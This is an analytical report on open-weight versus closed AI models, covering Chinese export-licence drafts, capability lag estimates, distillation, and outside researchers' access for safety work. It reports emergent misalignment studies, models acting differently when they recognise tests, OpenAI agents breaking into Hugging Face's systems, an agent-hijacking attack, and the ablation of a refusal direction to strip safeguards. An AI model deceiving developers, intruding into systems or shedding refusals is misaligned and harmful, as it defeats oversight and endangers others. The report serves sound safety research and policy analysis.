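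The bargaining argument is weaker for open models. China can refuse rare-earth technology to one country and sell it to another, but it can't do that with weights that anyone can download. To use a model as leverage, it would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights. Beijing therefore has to choose, model by model, between the influence it gains from free distribution and the leverage it gains from control, and the draft would allow either choice.

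The companies' behaviour so far fits the second reading better. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai reportedly took part in meetings in July. Whatever officials told them, Alibaba and Z.ai published the weights of their flagship models in August. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face on 4 November, after registration had become compulsory.

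But these releases don't show what will happen once licences are compulsory. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, since technology already public will be exempt. Moonshot may have released its model partly for that reason. A better test will come when a company applies to publish a restricted model under the final catalogue. If the ministry approves such applications within days, as it has promised, the rule will change little for open models. If approvals take months, or the final text drops the automatic licence for open-source technology, the first reading will be much more plausible.

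The timing of Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is weak evidence that the draft rules caused it. Alibaba launched the model on 16 November, the day after the consultation ended, and its 2.4 trillion parameters put it above the proposed threshold. But no rules changed that day. The registration duty was already a month old and the licence requirement had not begun, so if anything Alibaba had a reason to publish the weights quickly. It had also kept most earlier Max models closed and had commercial reasons to do so again. The draft may have influenced the decision, but Moonshot openly released a larger model under the same rules.

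## How capabilities spread when methods or weights are withheld

On most recent tests, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, even though the leading American laboratories have said little about their methods since GPT-4. Secrecy hasn't stopped capabilities from spreading, but it may have slowed their spread. The lag could grow quickly, because most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies that could keep their next ones closed.

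### Five channels

| Channel | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | A method, with evidence that it works | Data, chips, engineers and any details the paper omits | Embargoes and unpublished methods |
| Weights | A finished model | Hardware to run it | Keeping the weights private |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | A good model to train on them | Restricting access to the stronger model |
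| Staff who change employer | Experience of what worked and what failed | Chips and colleagues | Higher pay, contracts, immigration rules |
| Independent rediscovery | The knowledge that something is possible | Researchers, chips and time for failed experiments | Hiding the result itself |

Using a published method can be expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if a smaller company learnt a competitor's method on launch day, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the competitor kept improving. Richer companies also benefit from published research. DeepSeek's R1 popularised large mixture-of-experts designs among open models, according to USCC, and leading developers everywhere now use them.

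Someone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without repeating the research or the training. A developer can prevent this completely by keeping the weights private, unless someone leaks or steals them.

Distillation works even if the developer publishes no papers or weights, because a competitor can train on the answers the model gives to customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. That is 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, so distillation only supplements ordinary training.

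Distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models shows how much capability is lost. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

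The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scores less than five points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's capability distillation copied.

Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital likewise thinks distillation mainly closes the expensive last gap between a strong base model and a near-frontier one. It expects tougher enforcement to make distillation slower and more costly for Chinese companies, but not to end it. A developer could better protect its best model by offering it only to selected customers, but it would lose sales.

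Researchers who change jobs take knowledge that may not appear in any report, such as which experiments failed. This probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones. American companies rely heavily on Chinese talent, as KrASIA reports, and most Chinese researchers who moved to America have stayed. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Within the United States, researchers who move between companies, such as from DeepMind to Anthropic, spread methods among companies that all keep their flagship models closed.

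Independent rediscovery is the hardest channel to block, because selling a product reveals that it is possible. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its method four months later. DeepSeek used an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, while Epoch's figure for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

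### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI identified the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that date.

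The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up if that model beats the older one in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

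Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag was at least five months. By the more lenient rule, its lag would have been shorter if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in as few as one resample out of 20.

Epoch's frontier score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months should correspond to about five points:

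15 × 4/12 = 5

But Epoch measured an average gap of eight points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). At 15 points a year, that is a little over six months of progress, which matches the strict estimate. The lenient rule therefore seems to explain most of the discrepancy, and six months is the better estimate of how long open models take to match a closed model's score.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models lagged closed ones by about three months. The calculated lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap was seven points. Epoch plotted the best open and closed scores over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. Because the later estimate of four months used a different method and falls within that confidence interval, the two estimates don't establish that the lag has grown.

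The lag has also varied widely around this average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In 2024, however, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Both estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their most capable models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results.

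These figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present abilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 explains that this can be very different from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present abilities. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in early April. Kimi K2.6 passed 150 later that month, over eight months after GPT-5's release. The differences are small compared with the margin of error, so Epoch's lenient rule would probably count GPT-5 as matched earlier. Even so, a four-month lag today doesn't mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months.

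### Cyber skills and other tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

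AISI also ran longer tests on simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber abilities, so the headline range is somewhat generous to V4-Pro. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may fail them through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

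The open models were also much cheaper. A long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A capability may reach many more people when an open model catches up than it did when a closed model first had it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another estimate, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for cyber skills and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

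| Estimate | What it measures | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
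| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag has shortened since 2025. Epoch's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's latest range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities. They also don't indicate how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

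The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with Kimi K3, a Moonshot model released ten weeks later that rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those results show how quickly a lead can shrink, but they don't refute the estimate unless the benchmarks tested dangerous cyber skills.

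### Research that crosses the border

Researchers in China and the United States co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Such papers are a small minority at the top conferences. WIRED analysed 5,290 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the same number as the posters that NeurIPS (2025) lists, and found that 141 (2.7%) had authors at institutions in both countries.

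WIRED also counted US and Chinese papers that relied on the other country's models. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, while Alibaba's Qwen featured in more than 60 papers from US authors.

A rough comparison with The Economist's first-author totals for the conference suggests that about 5% of Chinese papers used Llama and about 3% of American papers used Qwen. These figures exclude researchers' use of their own country's models, so they can't show which family was more popular overall.

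Both families had public weights. Meta has now replaced Llama with a closed flagship, so Chinese researchers can't build on Meta's newest model in the same way.

### Measuring dependence on Chinese weights

China's narrow lead over the United States in Hugging Face downloads of recent models is new. Longpre and colleagues find that the United States had 27.5% of downloads since 2020, compared with 6.3% for China.

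These shares leave out many copies of Chinese models. If someone compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads count towards the uploader. lmstudio-community, a group that repackages models for use on personal computers, had 16.4% of recent downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Longpre and colleagues also track changes over time using a method that credits the original developer.

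Qwen has the most derivatives, which are models other people made by modifying it. USCC counted over 100,000 on Hugging Face by March 2026. Many people found Qwen worth modifying, but some of the derivatives are only compressed copies or abandoned experiments.

The Deep View reports that the Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads for all models over five years, counting each user at most once a day per model and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. The Qwen figure is probably a raw total, so dividing it by 2.2 billion would not give Qwen's share of downloads.

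Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Testing software can download the same model repeatedly without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small Meta model that one popular program downloads automatically. They reduce this problem by counting only downloads in a model's first year. A company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, has used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Hugging Face's figures don't include Cursor's customers. They also leave out people who use DeepSeek through its own app.

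Other measures have problems too. Chinese models rank highly in usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's data for similar reasons.

Augusto Marietti, who heads the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Companies that choose open models for their price could switch if a closed one became cheap enough, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean they depend on Chinese weights.

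### How open release could serve Chinese industry

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's working paper argues that open models strengthen China through two loops. In the digital loop, free weights and low prices attract users. Their improvements and feedback help developers make better models, which attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers adopt the models cheaply. Their operations produce specialised data that American companies would find hard to obtain, and developers use it to improve the next models.

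China has reason to prefer this approach. American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, according to estimates that USCC cites. Another estimate for China is $98 billion. A country with fewer chips gains more from models that need less computing power. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on one general index at a quarter of the price. The commission's paper leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

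The paper also argues that American export controls, which restrict the chips companies need to train frontier models, do little to stop Chinese factories from using existing models and collecting data.

The argument about adoption is convincing because a manufacturer can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its equipment and keep its data private. The argument about data is weaker, because a factory that downloads Qwen sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it chooses to. A hosted service, whether the model is open or closed, gives the developer more information about how people use it. For the physical loop to work, factories must share their data or train models themselves. Chinese policy encourages a market in such data by letting companies record it as an asset on their balance sheets, but that doesn't show how much data reaches model developers.

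Foreign manufacturers can download the same weights, so China's advantage would have to come from having more factories and adopting the models in them sooner.

### Whether closure slows diffusion

Open models have stayed within several months of the frontier on most measures since OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its flagship models, which suggests that secret methods are not a strong barrier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A frontier laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then competitors work out what it did and catch up. On this account, secrecy affects how long each cycle lasts but can't keep a method exclusive forever.

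But a short lag doesn't show that secrecy has no effect, because the lag might have been even shorter if American companies had published their methods. Epoch's first estimate starts in January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 report, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with. DeepSeek and others also described their own methods in detail, which may have made up for some of what American companies withheld.

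Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. If Chinese companies are behind mainly because they have fewer chips, full publication by OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the lag only a little. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Withholding weights would affect users more directly. On 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model in Epoch AI's data, led Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.6 private, users could have turned to GLM-5.1, which was 9.4 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, users might have had to fall back on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, which was 18.6 points behind, or about 15 months of progress at 15 points a year. The true effect would probably have been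 smaller, because some newer American open models, such as Google's Gemma 4, had no score.

In that case, the open-model lag would have grown even though Chinese companies were just as capable as before. To separate the two effects, analysts could track the best Chinese model, open or closed, alongside the best open-weight model from any country. In April the two measures would have been about the same, because Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than the closed Qwen3.6-Max preview that Alibaba released the same day.

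## What outside safety researchers can examine

Outside researchers can test a closed model's behaviour by sending it questions, but they need its weights to find out what inside it causes that behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently offered a few evaluators much deeper access, including to unreleased models. The companies choose those evaluators, and nobody else can repeat the evaluators' work.

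### Levels of access

| What the researcher gets | What she can do | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Online queries | Send prompts and record the answers | How often the model misbehaves in tests |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on new examples through the developer's service | Whether further training makes the model more dangerous |
| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal activity, or retrain it freely | Which internal processes produce a behaviour |
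| Training data and checkpoints | Search the data and compare copies saved during training | When a behaviour appeared and what may have caused it |
| Deployment records | Study real conversations, errors and incidents | Whom the model harms in practice, and how often |

A researcher can have one kind of access without the others. Downloading DeepSeek's weights, for example, doesn't provide the training data or any record of how people use the model. DeepSeek can't see what people do with copies on their own machines either, so releasing a model's weights can leave everyone with less complete records of how it is used.

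### A study that needed the weights

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. The researchers could run this experiment on a closed model because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, but without the weights they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see why training on code had changed its other answers.

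Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. They produced the same effect by training nine small additions to the model, called adapters, and leaving its original weights alone. When a pattern of internal activity x reaches an adapter, the adapter adds

(a · x) b

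Fine-tuning sets the lists of numbers a and b. The product a · x is a single number that measures how closely the activity x matches a, and the adapter adds the fixed pattern b in proportion to it. The researchers could therefore follow each adapter by watching one number. They found that six of the nine adapters contributed to misbehaviour in general, while two specialised in the subject of the fine-tuning data.

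They also took the model's average internal activity during harmful answers and subtracted the average during harmless ones. This gave them a direction d, which they could remove from the activity while the model was writing (with d scaled to length one):

x′ = x − (x · d) d

Removing d greatly reduced the harmful answers. It also reduced them in versions of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned with other data and larger adapters, which suggests that the versions misbehaved for a similar internal reason.

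With a closed model, Soligo and colleagues could have asked the test questions and, if the developer had accepted harmful training examples, perhaps done some fine-tuning. But they could not have chosen such an unusual adapter, recorded x or removed d.

Even with the weights, the researchers could not find out why Qwen's original training had left it prone to this effect, because Alibaba has not released the training data. A researcher could study that question in one of Ai2's fully open models by fine-tuning checkpoints from different stages of training. She would need deployment records to find out how often customers' own fine-tuned models go wrong.

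### Whether results carry over to closed flagships

There appears to be no published count of safety papers that rely on Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek models. WIRED's counts of NeurIPS 2025 papers that used Llama or Qwen cover all subjects. An analyst could count the safety papers by searching them for the names of the models they tested.

Researchers can keep using the Llama and Qwen weights they already have even if Meta and Alibaba never release another model. But those models will resemble the latest flagship models less each year, so it matters whether results on them also hold for closed models.

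Emergent misalignment does seem to carry over, at least to GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then compared that model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found several patterns that controlled the misbehaviour and called the strongest a "toxic persona". This is broadly similar to the result on Qwen, although the method was different. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o.

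One successful case doesn't show that other results will carry over. Qwen2.5-14B has less than 1% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it may be unable to do some of the things that worry people about flagship models. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has found with OpenAI that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A small model might look more trustworthy than a large one because it can't recognise the test.

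An explanation found in a small open model is best treated as a hypothesis about a closed flagship model. Outsiders can check whether the flagship behaves as the hypothesis predicts, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to the model's internals, can check the internal cause. Large open models such as Kimi K3 are closer to the flagships in size, but few university groups have the hardware to run them.

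### Research on harm after release

Some harms appear only when people use a product, and access to the model's weights doesn't help researchers much in studying them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined how much researchers publish about these harms. It covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

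The study reports 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439 in total. But its separate totals for companies and universities add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer, so the larger total may count the safety papers twice. Safety papers make up 12.5% of the larger total and 14.3% of the smaller one.

Strauss and colleagues count 3,578 papers from the universities and 1,527 from the companies, with credit for joint papers divided between them. The companies' papers received more citations, about 120,000 compared with 79,000. Companies also devoted slightly more of their output to safety (16%, compared with 12%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for safety research than any of the universities, so the companies that control access to closed models also produce much of the most influential safety research.

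Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers concerned high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities wrote 53 papers on misinformation and the companies wrote eight. The universities wrote 28 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, and the companies wrote 24, but accuracy made up twice as large a share of the companies' papers. None of the papers on behavioural risks dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

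The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for a short list of words. The medical list, for example, included "hospital" and "clinician" but apparently not "patient". The search also excluded system cards, where companies report some of this work. Even if it found only half of the relevant papers, about nine in ten papers would still be about something else.

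Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence of harm, because it could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Universities also publish little on the subject, but probably for a different reason: companies don't share their conversation logs and incident reports. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of these records and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for companies that take part.

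### Access without publication

Companies can let outsiders study a model without publishing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give researchers free credits to query their models. The credits make behavioural tests cheaper but don't let researchers examine the models' internal workings.

Government institutes have received more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with the American and British institutes. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, its attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

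OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed, so that AISI could test for biological misuse. A tester with such a version can find out whether the model has dangerous knowledge, which an ordinary customer can't tell from a refusal. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the partnerships worked.

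METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had similar access at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

Outside reviewers can also see documents that the public can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a risk report. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on private evidence, which helps readers judge how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check that evidence themselves.

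### The embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the summer of 2026, and Apollo says that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem.

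In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Their companies have since chosen the following organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
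| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Early stage, with more limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | Findings, subject to redactions |
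| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

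METR probably got better terms than Anthropic first wanted. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

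OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. This is more than anyone gets by downloading an open-weight model. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

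Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so, which lets them know that part of the evidence is missing.

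These terms give evaluators less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to talk to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

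The disagreement became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

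If Apollo finds that even one training run rewarded deception, it has found a real problem. But because its scope is narrow, a favourable report would not rule out the same problem in a run it did not see. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Evaluators also depend on the companies to hire them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. A company that chooses and pays its evaluators could favour those it expects to be lenient, even if it never edits their reports. Letting a public body assign evaluators from an approved list would reduce that risk.

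### What Chinese developers disclose about safety

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for particular models. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

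The low percentage partly reflects how SemiAnalysis counted. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis required a specific result on a topic such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities, and did not apply one model's result to its other sizes or versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest would score one out of eight. This rule is strict but reasonable, since a small version can behave differently from a large one. Without a similar count for American companies, though, the 3.6% can't show how much less Chinese companies disclose.

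The count also doesn't measure how much testing the companies do privately. According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal risk-management systems. Readers can't connect that statement to the results for any one model except R1, whose safety tests DeepSeek published during peer review.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded nine companies on safety in July 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026). Alibaba and Z.ai were also in the bottom half. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth in one passage and just behind seventh-placed xAI in another. The lower placing is more likely to be right because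 DeepSeek received a failing grade.

The institute used public information and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect their failure to respond. Companies outside China also received poor grades, including xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French and came last. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, as the three Chinese companies do, so it is hard to tell from the index whether grades are related to nationality or to releasing weights.

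### The arguments for withholding and for scrutiny

The main safety argument for withholding weights is that a developer can't undo a release. If someone finds a dangerous use for a closed model, the developer can block that use, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. The developer can't do any of this with copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

Users can also remove safeguards from weights they have downloaded. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, the researchers found one direction in the internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. When they removed it, using the same kind of subtraction that Soligo and colleagues used on harmful answers, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. The study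 supports both sides, because it shows how fragile these safeguards are, and the researchers needed the weights to discover this.

Developers can make a release safer by removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge, even when later trained on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The results support the filtering that Moonshot and Tencent say they did, though less strongly for cyberattacks, which draw on ordinary programming skills.

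Withholding a model protects people only while similar abilities aren't available elsewhere. Since open models trail the frontier in cyber skills by only about four to seven months, a single company's decision to withhold a model may delay access to such abilities only briefly. That delay can still be valuable, for instance if software companies use it to fix weaknesses that the new model can find.

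The argument for scrutiny is strongest when a safety claim depends on how a model works internally. Hundreds of researchers can repeat the experiments on Qwen and look for mistakes, but the public has to trust OpenAI's account of what its researchers found inside GPT-4o. Embedded evaluators can check some of these claims, but OpenAI's dispute with Apollo shows how much their work depends on the company's permission.

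But publishing weights would not replace those evaluators. The weights of a finished model don't show what earlier versions did inside the company or how well its staff supervised them. Outsiders need access to the company to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a strong reason to wait and give evaluators access first if the model has new and dangerous abilities. Releasing an older model adds much less risk if it is no more capable than models people can already download. For example, OpenAI could publish GPT-4o's weights. This might reveal some of OpenAI's methods to competitors, but it would let outsiders test the company's explanation of emergent misalignment on the original model.
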